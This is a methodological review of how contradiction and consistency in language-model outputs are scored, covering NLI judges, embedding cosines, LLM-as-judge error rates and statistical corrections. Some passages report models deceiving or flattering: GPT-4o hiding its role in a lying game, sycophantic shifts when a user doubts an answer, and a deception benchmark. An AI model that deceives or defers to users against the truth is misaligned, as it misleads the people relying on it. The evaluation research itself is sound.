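ContraDoc, a dataset for testing contradiction detection, is closer to that situation. It has 449 documents in which one sentence contradicts the rest, and 442 consistent ones, with an average length of about 37 sentences. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several prompting methods to ask GPT-4o whether each document contradicted itself. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and assumes that only 5% of documents contain a contradiction.

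| Method | Inconsistent documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 76% | 40% | 9% |
| Majority vote over repeated runs | 79% | 30% | 12% |
| Direct question, then a review of the answer | 67% | 14% | 20% |

GPT-4o's false-positive rate as a judge varied by a factor of nearly three with the wording and number of prompts, so no single error rate describes it. The review step isn't a reliable fix. With Llama 3.2 90B, it reduced false positives to 12%, but the model then flagged only 27% of the inconsistent documents.

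GPT-4o was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. When it correctly flagged a document after one direct question, the evidence it quoted included the contradictory sentence only 70% of the time. Its detection rate falls from 76% to 54% if only the cases where it quoted that sentence are counted.

These false-positive rates don't apply to pairs of short answers, because false alarms add up over a long document or conversation. A document of 37 sentences contains 666 pairs of sentences, so if false alarms were independent, a rate below 0.1% per pair would be enough to flag 40% of consistent documents. The same judge could therefore be very accurate on two isolated answers and poor on a whole transcript. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer judges may do much better on both.

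*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on long documents, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint, a specialised tool that predates LLMs, reported five contradictions, all in one policy and all false positives. The LLMs identified substantially more contradictions than the older tools.

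Two of the researchers checked the reported contradictions by hand and agreed about 90% of the time. They had no complete list of the real contradictions in the policies, so the study can't show how many the LLMs missed. The study does support the view that current LLMs are better at finding contradictions than the specialised tools they are replacing.

### Errors that judges share

Using two LLM judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *FPCO-Dialog*, the kappa between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.96, well above the kappa between either judge and a person. A rough calculation from the other kappas suggests it would have been about 0.83 if the people and the judges had all made independent mistakes. So the two judges must have disagreed with the human labels on many of the same responses. They may share a blind spot, or both may apply the written criterion more literally than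 the researchers did. In either case, their agreement with each other makes them look more accurate than they are.

A judge may also make the same errors as the model it judges. Ma and colleagues included both judges among the 20 models they evaluated, but the human check covered only 18 responses per model, too few to show whether either judge scored its own responses more leniently.

*Anchor and Check* has indirect evidence on this. Chejarla tested eight open models on six sets of questions. When a model's main answer was wrong, a second sample from the same model repeated it 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the question set. A model from a different family gave that wrong answer 19% to 44% of the time.

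Such errors matter whenever a contradiction depends on a fact. Suppose one of a model's answers places a summit in Sydney and another places it in Australia's capital. A judge that also treats Sydney as the capital will not detect the conflict. Chejarla measured how models answer questions, not how they judge pairs, so the rates for judging could be quite different. Still, the results give some reason to expect that a model will miss contradictions that depend on its own factual errors, and that a judge from another model family will miss fewer of them.

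## Published results that rest on these scores

An error in a score matters to a published result only if it could have produced or hidden that result, which depends on how the researchers used the score and what they compared it with. A classifier that flags too many consistent answers as contradictions can still rank chatbots fairly well, as DECODE's did, but it can't support a claim that a third of a model's answers contain contradictions.

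### Consistency as one part of honesty

*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's honesty into three parts: knowing the limits of its knowledge, not deceiving people, and being consistent. It tests nine models on ten tasks, four of them for consistency. None of those four uses an NLI judge or an encoder to compare answers.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Five layouts of the same 400 questions | Gap between the best and worst accuracy |
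| Worked examples whose correct option is always (A) | Share of its usual accuracy that the model loses |
| The model reviews its own answer | Share of answers it calls reasonable |
| The user doubts the answer and suggests a wrong one | Share of answers the model keeps |

The first task uses GPT-4o to mark answers as right or wrong, and scoring the other three requires only option letters or keywords. The faults of NLI judges and embeddings therefore can't have produced these results.

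The tasks also have weaknesses. A model that gets only questions 1 to 200 right in one layout and only questions 201 to 400 right in another has an accuracy gap of zero, even though its answers changed. A tendency to agree with the user raises one score and lowers another, which could explain Llama 3 70B's results. It called 94.4% of its own answers reasonable, the highest share of the nine models, but kept only 33.6% of them when a user suggested something else, the lowest share.

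To combine the tasks, Chern and colleagues rescale each score so that the best of the nine models gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The accuracy gaps between layouts ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 percentage points, while the share of answers that models kept when doubted ranged from 33.6% to 94.2%. After rescaling, the two ranges count equally, and adding a tenth model could change the other models' scores.

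GPT-4o scored highest for consistency, at 96.3 out of 100, but it also hid its role in 96.9% of its responses when playing a werewolf in a party game that rewards lying. Across the nine models, the published totals for consistency and deceptiveness have a rank correlation of about 0.37, so the more consistent models were, if anything, slightly more deceptive. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, and Chern and colleagues suspect that some of the weaker ones lied less in another task because they reasoned badly. They also accept that inconsistency may come from how models generate text, and don't try to separate this from dishonesty. Their results are good evidence that small changes made these models unstable, but don't show whether any of the instability was dishonest.

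### Is 99% a high cosine?

An embedding score means little without a baseline from unrelated texts. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of users' replies. The answers shared few words with the summaries, but the average cosine similarity was between 99.1% and 99.5% for every model. The researchers conclude that the models preserved the meaning while changing the wording.

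One of their own examples makes this hard to accept. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, the summary mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among other things. Gemma 2 answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary did not mention. The cosine similarity was still 99.52%, above Gemma 2's average.

The encoder is the likely reason. The researchers averaged the word vectors of RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words rather than to place sentences by meaning. If all such averages share a large common part, every pair will have a high cosine, just as the large topic number kept the cosine high in the toy encoder. Pairing each answer with the summary for a different question would test this. The main results don't include that comparison, so we don't know how much of the 99% reflects shared meaning.

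An NLI judge, bart-large-mnli, labelled only 3.4% to 9.0% of the pairs as entailment and 86% to 90% as neutral. A summary of what several people consider mysterious neither entails nor rules out one more mystery, so the low entailment rate doesn't show that the answers were bad. The low contradiction rate (4% to 7%) is also weak evidence that the models agreed with people, since a list of varied opinions is hard to contradict. The researchers also removed answers with phrases such as "as an AI", so evaluators can't draw conclusions about self-referential text from these figures.

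### Five adjectives for a state of mind

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focusing, and then to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives. In the control conditions, the models wrote a history of Rome, generated ideas about consciousness, or did nothing before describing their state. The researchers used an encoder to turn each list of adjectives into a vector, then averaged the cosine similarities between the vectors for all pairs of lists in each condition.

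| First task | Mean cosine | Sample list from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on focusing | 0.657 | Focused, present, recursive, self-referential, disciplined |
| History of Rome | 0.628 | Observant, sequential, disciplined, informative, analytical |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | Operational, algorithmic, non-conscious, responsive, informational |
| None | 0.603 | Computational, informational, responsive, immaterial, analytical |

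Berg and colleagues interpret the higher figure as convergence on a shared state, and argue that this is hard to reconcile with ordinary role-play. They don't claim to have shown that the models are conscious.

The difference from the history condition is only 0.029. The published test statistic implies that individual cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a random pair from the focusing condition would be more similar than a random pair from the history condition about 57% of the time. The reported p-value of about $10^{-55}$ makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the test treats 9,591 pairs as independent when they come from only 139 lists, each of which appears in 138 pairs. About one pair in seven compares two lists from the same model, which can't show that different models converge. Averaging the cosines within each of the 21 pairs of models before testing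 would be fairer.

Another problem is that the prompts supplied much of the vocabulary. The focusing prompt contains the words "self-referential", "loop", "focus", "present" and "disciplined". The published samples include one list per model for each condition. Six of the seven focusing lists include "present", and six of the seven history lists include "informative", which is in the history prompt. By a rough count, 14 of the 35 adjectives in the focusing lists and 17 of the 35 in the history lists repeat or adapt a word from the prompt. The prompts for the other two conditions supplied hardly any suitable adjectives, and those conditions had the lowest cosines.

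Copying can explain why both of these conditions scored higher than the other two, but not why focusing scored higher than history. The subject of the prompt might explain that difference. Words for attention, such as "attentive" and "concentrated", are close in meaning, whereas an essay on Rome suggests a looser set, such as "chronological", "concise" and "foundational". A state that different models really share would also raise the cosine, so the cosine alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could ask models that haven't done the exercise to read the prompt and choose five adjectives for it. If those lists were just as similar, the prompt alone would be enough to explain the convergence.

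High similarity also wouldn't show that the models agree about having experiences, because encoders distinguish only weakly between a word like "conscious" and its negation.

These doubts don't apply to the paper's main finding, which relies on an LLM judge instead of embeddings. The judge classified each full answer by whether it reported an experience. After the focusing prompt, 66% to 100% of answers did, depending on the model. Almost none did in the control conditions, except with Claude 4 Opus, which reported experience in 82% of trials after the history task and in all trials with no task.

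### Removing what every answer shares

Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in their own metric and corrected it. They asked models the same Korean-language questions about decisions in a student's life ten times each, and measured how close the answers were with a score they call Semantic Integrity:

$$SI = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \bar{\mathbf{e}})$$

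Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of answer $i$, $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ is the average of all $K$ vectors, and a score of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way. Comparing answers with their own average gives higher numbers than comparing them in pairs. If the vectors have equal length and $p$ is the mean cosine over pairs, then

$$SI = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,p}{K}}$$

With ten answers, an SI of 0.96 corresponds to a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.91. Ten answers whose vectors are all at right angles to each other would still score 0.32.

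The researchers wanted to know whether models become more consistent when they have to separate facts, inferences and emotional signals before deciding. Their full prompt also required answers in JSON, which labels each part, so they tested the two requirements separately on 12 recent models.

| Instruction | Mean SI |
|---|---|
| Answer freely | 0.960 |
| Use JSON | 0.977 |
| Separate facts, inferences and emotions, in free text | 0.981 |
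| Both | 0.985 |

Labels such as "fact" recur in every JSON answer, and identical words bring embeddings closer together, which raises the consistency score. When Lee and Park removed the labels and punctuation and recomputed the embeddings, the effect of JSON alone fell from 1.87 standard deviations to −0.20, indistinguishable from zero. The effect of separating facts, inferences and emotions remained large, at 2.24.

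Some shared text probably survived this correction. A model told to list the facts restates the same scenario every time, whether or not its decision changes. In a further experiment with sham structures, the researchers attributed about 45% of the improvement to structure of any kind. They also rejected encoders designed mainly for English because these gave nearly all the Korean answers very high scores and showed no effect. The reason is sensible, but it means they chose their encoder knowing how it would affect the result.

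Lee and Park describe SI as a measure of similarity, not of correct reasoning or good decisions, and warn that answers can converge on the same error. They also recorded which action the model chose. In one experiment, the chosen action differed in 38.5% of comparisons even though SI was 0.974. Giving the model its earlier answer as context cut those changes to 6.9%, but SI fell slightly, to 0.966. Someone who looked only at SI would have concluded that the models had become a little less consistent.

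### A contradiction rate without an error rate

Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, asked four models 100 questions about COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. The questions came from passages in reports and journal articles, and bart-large-mnli compared each of the 400 answers with the passage behind the question. It labelled 246 answers as neutral, 131 as contradictions and 23 as entailed. Hasan calls the contradiction rate of 32.8% alarming and treats it as a direct sign of factual disagreement with the sources.

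The study reports no human check of these labels, so the true rate could be very different. If the classifier catches 80% of real contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers, a measured rate of 32.8% implies a true rate of about 33%. If it still catches 80% but wrongly flags 30% of the others, the true rate is about 6%. False alarms are plausible because a classifier that assumes reference determinacy could flag figures from two different outbreaks as contradictory. But the models may also have made many mistakes. Someone who knows the subject could largely settle the question by reading the 131 flagged answers and a sample of the others.

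The comparison between models is also uncertain. GPT-4 had no entailed answers and a contradiction rate of 38%, compared with 25% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. Hasan suggests that GPT-4's training rewards confident answers. But GPT-4 may have added correct details that weren't in the passage, which would rule out entailment. An NLI judge's accuracy can also vary with which model wrote the answers, so the gap in contradictions might partly reflect differences in writing style.

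Hasan then combines three measures into a "hybrid" score, weighting NLI at 50%, cosine similarity to the passage at 30%, and an LLM judge's rating at 20%. The hybrid score correlates with the NLI score at 0.91, which Hasan presents as support for the hybrid score's validity. But a strong correlation is unsurprising, because the NLI score makes up half of the hybrid score.

A bigger problem is that the judge's ratings in the analysis were synthetic. Hasan discloses that the program substituted them because a data file was missing. The paper nonetheless presents the near-zero correlation (0.015) between these ratings and the NLI contradictions as evidence that the two methods capture different things, which synthetic ratings can't show.

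### Comparing choices instead of sentences

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by having the model choose from fixed options. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, did this with more than 8,000 questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each option, and checked whether it changed when they reworded the question, translated it, or asked a related one. If $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities for two versions of a question, and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

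$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, a complete switch from "yes" to "no" gives 1, while a drop in the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% gives only 0.007. For larger sets of questions, the researchers measured how far each distribution was from a central one. On that scale, the highest possible inconsistency with two options is about 0.46.

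This measure doesn't compare sentences, so negations, hedges and stock disclaimers can't distort it. Moore and colleagues also gave the questions to people, which most studies of consistency don't do. Across related questions on one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. Readers need the human figure to judge whether 0.19 is good, because related questions can have different answers for good reasons. For example, someone may find euthanasia morally acceptable but oppose legalising it.

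The comparison probably overstates how consistent the models are relative to people, though. People gave single answers, which the researchers treated as probabilities of 0 or 1. A person who is almost undecided and answers "yes" once and "no" once therefore counts as completely inconsistent, while an equally undecided model counts as almost fully consistent. Sampling one answer at a time from the models would make the comparison fairer.

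Fixed options also have biases. Moore and colleagues found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. But in the English questions about the United States, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said "yes" would look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. This could explain part of the result for related questions, but probably not the similar result for reworded questions, because rewording should not change what "yes" means.

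The main drawback of multiple-choice questions is that people rarely talk to assistants that way. Moore and colleagues also collected open-ended answers and used Llama 3 to classify which side each one supported. Most models were somewhat less consistent in this format, so multiple-choice results may overstate how consistent a model is in conversation. Llama 3's classifications agreed substantially with those of two other language models (a median kappa of 0.7), but agreement between models doesn't show that people would have read the answers the same way. Reducing an answer to "supports" or "opposes" also discards its conditions and hedges, which matter most when testing whether a model overstates its confidence.

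### Ratings that move with a tool's description

Numerical ratings can show whether a self-report responds to something that should be irrelevant. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, as they tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the models had to rate how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7 and describe it in a few words. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal strain and restoring a neutral state, but that did nothing to help with the task.

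After a model used this tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although no model ever completed the task. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The words changed much less clearly than the ratings. Positive descriptions rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and negative ones fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, a shift that could easily be chance. An evaluator who only sorted the words into positive, neutral and negative would probably have missed the effect.

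Some of the fall in ratings may come from timing. The tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Timing can't easily explain why ratings also stayed lower over whole sessions when the tool was available. Triggering the tool at random moments would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the tool.

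Szeider doesn't conclude that the models were lying. The reports may be inaccurate, or they may accurately describe an internal state that the wording of the tool changed. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. Ratings such as 5 before and 3 after therefore don't contradict each other in a way that matters for honesty, because the model could have given each one sincerely.

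### Pairing words with choices

Another design compares a model's description of itself with its choices. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to models that play a particular user. The model first rates its character on six personality traits, such as assertiveness. It then picks one of several actions in each of 30 imagined situations, where every action has a preset score. It also writes free answers to 18 further prompts, which an LLM judge scores for the same traits.

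The self-ratings correlated more strongly with the choices (0.69 to 0.80, depending on the dataset) than with the judge's scores for the free answers (0.59 to 0.71). This could be due to noise in the judge's scores or to a real difference between how the characters choose and how they write. Constant gaps between two sets of scores don't lower a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that penalises them. Its values were lower, especially for the free answers.

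For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, the researchers also compared the self-ratings with personality ratings from an online community. The correlation averaged 0.62, so the self-ratings contained information about the characters. But because the same model produces both the self-ratings and the choices, a general habit of that model could make them agree. The researchers therefore present their method as a check of internal consistency, not of how faithfully a model imitates a person.

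An evaluator could test statement (c), "I prefer clear questions", in a similar way, by repeatedly offering the assistant a clear question and a vague one and recording which it answers. If it usually chose the vague one, its conduct would conflict with its statement, and the evaluator could see this without an NLI judge. The test wouldn't work for (d), "I cannot tell whether I have preferences", because any pattern of choices is compatible with it. Even for (c), a model might choose clear questions because they are easier to answer well, so a match would support (c) as a description of its conduct without showing that it has anything like a felt preference.

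## Checks to pass before a score is used

A test has construct validity if its results are good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which can't be observed directly, and neither can honesty in a language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. Only 53% came with evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reminds reviewers that a metric's popularity doesn't make it valid. For example, the model microsoft/deberta-large-mnli is a very common choice for semantic entropy, but an evaluator can't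 tell from that how it handles "I have no preferences".

It is established practice to define the concept, have several people label a sample, and correct a measured rate for known errors, but no published standard seems to cover consistency scores. The following recommendations are inferred from how these judges fail: the rules below for hedges, revisions and roles; running shortcut tests on the evaluated models' own answers; and matching checks to uses. Nobody appears to have tested whether following them leads to better conclusions.

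### Write the definition first

The evaluator should begin by writing down what counts as a contradiction. A workable rule is that two answers contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same speaker, in the same role, at the same time and with the same tools. Some cases need a decision of their own:

- "I have no preferences" and "I may have something like preferences" differ in commitment, so the evaluator counts them separately from conflicts in content.
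- "I was wrong, I can open it" openly corrects an earlier answer and belongs in its own category.
- A statement that a model makes while playing a character is compared only with other statements by that character.

Brackin (2026) used a definition of this kind in *Privacy Washing*, an audit of website privacy policies. The audit looked for promises that the same policy undermines elsewhere, such as "we do not sell your personal information" in a policy that also describes giving data to advertisers. Three language models judged each pair of statements, using a prompt that listed what does not count as a contradiction. For example, a company that says it "may" share data does not contradict itself by sharing it. The prompt also excluded statements about different products, but the judges still confirmed some conflicts between a promise about one product and a general statement about the company.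 Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of verdicts against the written definition.

The definition should also specify how much evidence a judge needs. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft pipeline that uses a written specification and a simulated user to generate test conversations, then has an LLM judge score the transcripts. They applied it to deception, defined as a statement that conflicts with a declared reference or claims more than the reference supports. In the baseline run, the judge found no deception in 82% of 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. They then changed only the standard of evidence, keeping the same transcripts, judge and definition. The share with no deception was about 80% when the judge had to flag anything plausible, and above 90% when it had to flag only unambiguous cases. New conversations generated under the original specification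 gave 82% to 87%, so the stricter standard had a larger effect than ordinary variation between runs.

### Label the models' own answers

At least two people should independently label a sample of answer pairs from the models being evaluated. If only one person labels the sample, a disagreement with the judge could mean that the judge is wrong, the person is wrong or the definition is vague.

Human labels are not always better than model labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 language models and themselves as coders. The recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that the humans also disagreed on. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement. Nakamura and colleagues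 therefore suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people review. Reviewing those texts is a good way to improve a definition before the final labelling, but it can't replace reviewing a random sample, because models that share a mistake will not disagree about it.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for deciding whether an LLM judge can take over from people. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items:

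1. Leave out one annotator and compare both that person's labels and the judge's with the labels of everyone else.
2. Work out how often the judge agrees with the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person agrees at least as well as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
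4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, all from 2024, passed under at least one prompting method. Results varied a good deal between tasks, so a judge that passes on one task still needs testing on another.

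A judge that never flags a contradiction can pass the basic test when contradictions are rare. If 2% of answer pairs are contradictions, that judge is right 98% of the time. A perfect annotator would beat it by only two percentage points, well within the smallest suggested allowance. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top mark would pass on one of the datasets, where people gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with their source.

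Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is. In a random sample of 100 pairs with two contradictions, each contradiction gets a weight of 50 and every other pair gets about 1. By their formula, this sample is only as informative as about eight equally weighted items, so an evaluator who wants to use the test on rare contradictions has to find more of them.

Labelling only the pairs that a judge flags reveals nothing about the contradictions it missed. Labelling a few unflagged pairs as well doesn't help much. If 884 unflagged pairs contain two contradictions, a random 100 of them will include neither about 79% of the time. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the evaluator can ask the model questions that are likely to provoke contradictions, or have people write some. The estimate may be too high, since DECODE's classifier did better on contradictions written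 by crowd workers than on those produced by chatbots.

### Test for shortcuts

Evaluators can check a judge by pairing each answer with an answer to an unrelated question and running the judge again. This adapts the hypothesis-only tests that researchers use to audit NLI datasets. If the judge flags 12% of the real pairs and 9% of the scrambled ones as inconsistent, most of its flags probably come from the wording of single answers or from treating any two texts as descriptions of the same event. If the scrambled rate is 3% for one model and 9% for another, a comparison of their consistency scores is in doubt.

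Minimal pairs made from the models' own answers can show which words cause a judge's errors. The evaluator adds a negation that reverses the meaning, a negation that leaves the answers compatible, or a hedge, and checks by hand that each edit had the intended effect. Fifty pairs of each kind are enough to detect a serious fault but not to establish that a judge is nearly perfect, because a judge that makes no mistakes on 50 pairs could still have a true error rate as high as about 6% on such pairs.

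An LLM judge's prompt also needs to be tested. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judging prompt that people considered equivalent, such as "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" They gave these to five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, and compared the verdicts. Agreement between versions, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two sets of labels), averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 when they ran the same prompt repeatedly. Agreement between versions was 0.69 when the models judged whether an answer was faithful to a source, the task closest to comparing two answers. A concrete question may therefore be safer than a vague one. In some settings, rewording the prompt reversed the ranking of the evaluated models.

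Subasic and colleagues call sensitivity to prompt wording universal, but they have little evidence about newer judges. They compared GPT-5.1's verdicts with GPT-4o's, and two models can disagree even if neither is sensitive to wording. An evaluator can test a newer judge by running a few hundred pairs through five versions of the prompt. Combining verdicts from several versions also made the results more stable.

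### Fix the cut-off before seeing the results

Converting scores into a count of contradictions requires a cut-off, and an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can unintentionally make a model look better or worse. The evaluator should choose the cut-off, the judge and its prompt using one set of labelled pairs, then measure the error rates on another.

Brackin's audit shows how much a cut-off can affect results. A pair of statements reached the judges only if an encoder gave it a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a value Brackin chose after looking at some of the same policies. On a set of policies from 2026, raising the cut-off to 0.6 would have excluded 75% of the confirmed contradictions. In a later run with different models, removing the cut-off raised the share of companies with a confirmed contradiction from 13.0% to 20.3%. Brackin reports all of this, so readers can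 see how far the headline figure depends on the cut-off.

### What a flag means when contradictions are rare

Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 2% are true contradictions, with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contradictions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other pairs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

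The judge flags 11.6% of the pairs, nearly six times the true rate, and only 18 of the 116 flags (15.5%) are right. A judge with 99% specificity would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 98, and nearly two thirds of its flags would be right.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be recovered from the flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

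$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Here the correction gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016/0.8 = 2%. It fixes the total but doesn't show which 18 flags are right.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for LLM judges. In their simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They assumed that the judge's error rates were the same on the labelled pairs and on the rest.

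### Error rates for each model

That assumption can fail when the evaluator tests another model. Suppose a second model also contradicts itself in 2% of pairs, but it hedges more, and the judge mistakes some of its hedges for contradictions. The judge's specificity on this model's answers is therefore only 80%, while its sensitivity is still 90%. The judge flags 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2, or 21.4%, of the pairs.

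Correcting the second model's measured rate with the first model's error rates gives (0.214 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or about 14%. The second model then appears to contradict itself seven times as often as the first, although their true rates are equal. Using the second model's own error rates gives 0.014/0.7, or 2%, the same as for the first model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to difficult biology questions, on which Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Both judges marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both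 confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each evaluated model. J is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so when it is small, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected score. For one judge in the biology test, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A clear difference in J between models rules out correcting them with shared error rates, but shared rates can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

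### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

Evaluators estimate error rates from a limited number of labels, and the correction magnifies any mistake. In the first example, where specificity was 90%, estimating it as 91% would give a corrected rate of 3.2% instead of 2%, and estimating it as 89% would give 0.8%.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. Let $f$ be the flagged rate among $n$ pairs and $t$ the corrected rate. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, estimated from $m_1$ labelled contradictions, and $c$ the specificity, estimated from $m_0$ labelled non-contradictions. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

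$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s + c - 1)^2}$$

If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the 95% interval for the corrected rate across the 1,000 pairs would be 2% plus or minus about 2.5 points. If the evaluator estimated those error rates from 100 labelled contradictions and 100 labelled non-contradictions, the interval would widen to plus or minus about 7.6 points, and the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

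Almost all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because nearly all pairs are non-contradictions and $t^2$ is tiny. When contradictions are rare, most of the labels should go to non-contradictions. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the first estimates to divide the remaining labels. Here, their rule would give roughly eight non-contradictions per contradiction. With 200 labels divided that way, the interval shrinks to about 6 points either side.

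The evaluator could also skip the judge and have people label 200 randomly chosen pairs. By a similar approximation, this gives 2% plus or minus about 1.9 points, a far better estimate from the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited items. By that formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity does better only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.6% to match human labels alone.

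Their tests on real data gave mixed results. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, beat human labels alone at estimating how often people preferred one chatbot's replies to another's. GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone on an easier benchmark. An evaluator who wants to estimate the overall rate of a rare contradiction may therefore gain little from a judge unless the judge is very accurate.

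### Combining a few labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with automatic scores for many more items. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic version for a judge that answers yes or no. The evaluator subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the large set. Suppose people label another 200 random pairs from the same model and find 5 contradictions (2.5%), while the judge flags 24 of the pairs (12%). The judge's rate is 9.5 percentage points too high, so the estimate for the main set is 11.6% − 9.5%, or 2.1%.

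This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, but the basic version can be very imprecise. By the variance formula in that paper, a 90% accurate judge with a true rate of 2% makes the variance more than four times as large as using the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a more flexible version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. For rates, it amounts to

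$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda\,(F - f)$$

where $h$ is the human rate on the labelled sample, $f$ is the judge's rate on the same sample, and $F$ is the judge's rate on the large set. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight can't do worse than human labels alone, apart from the error in estimating the weight.

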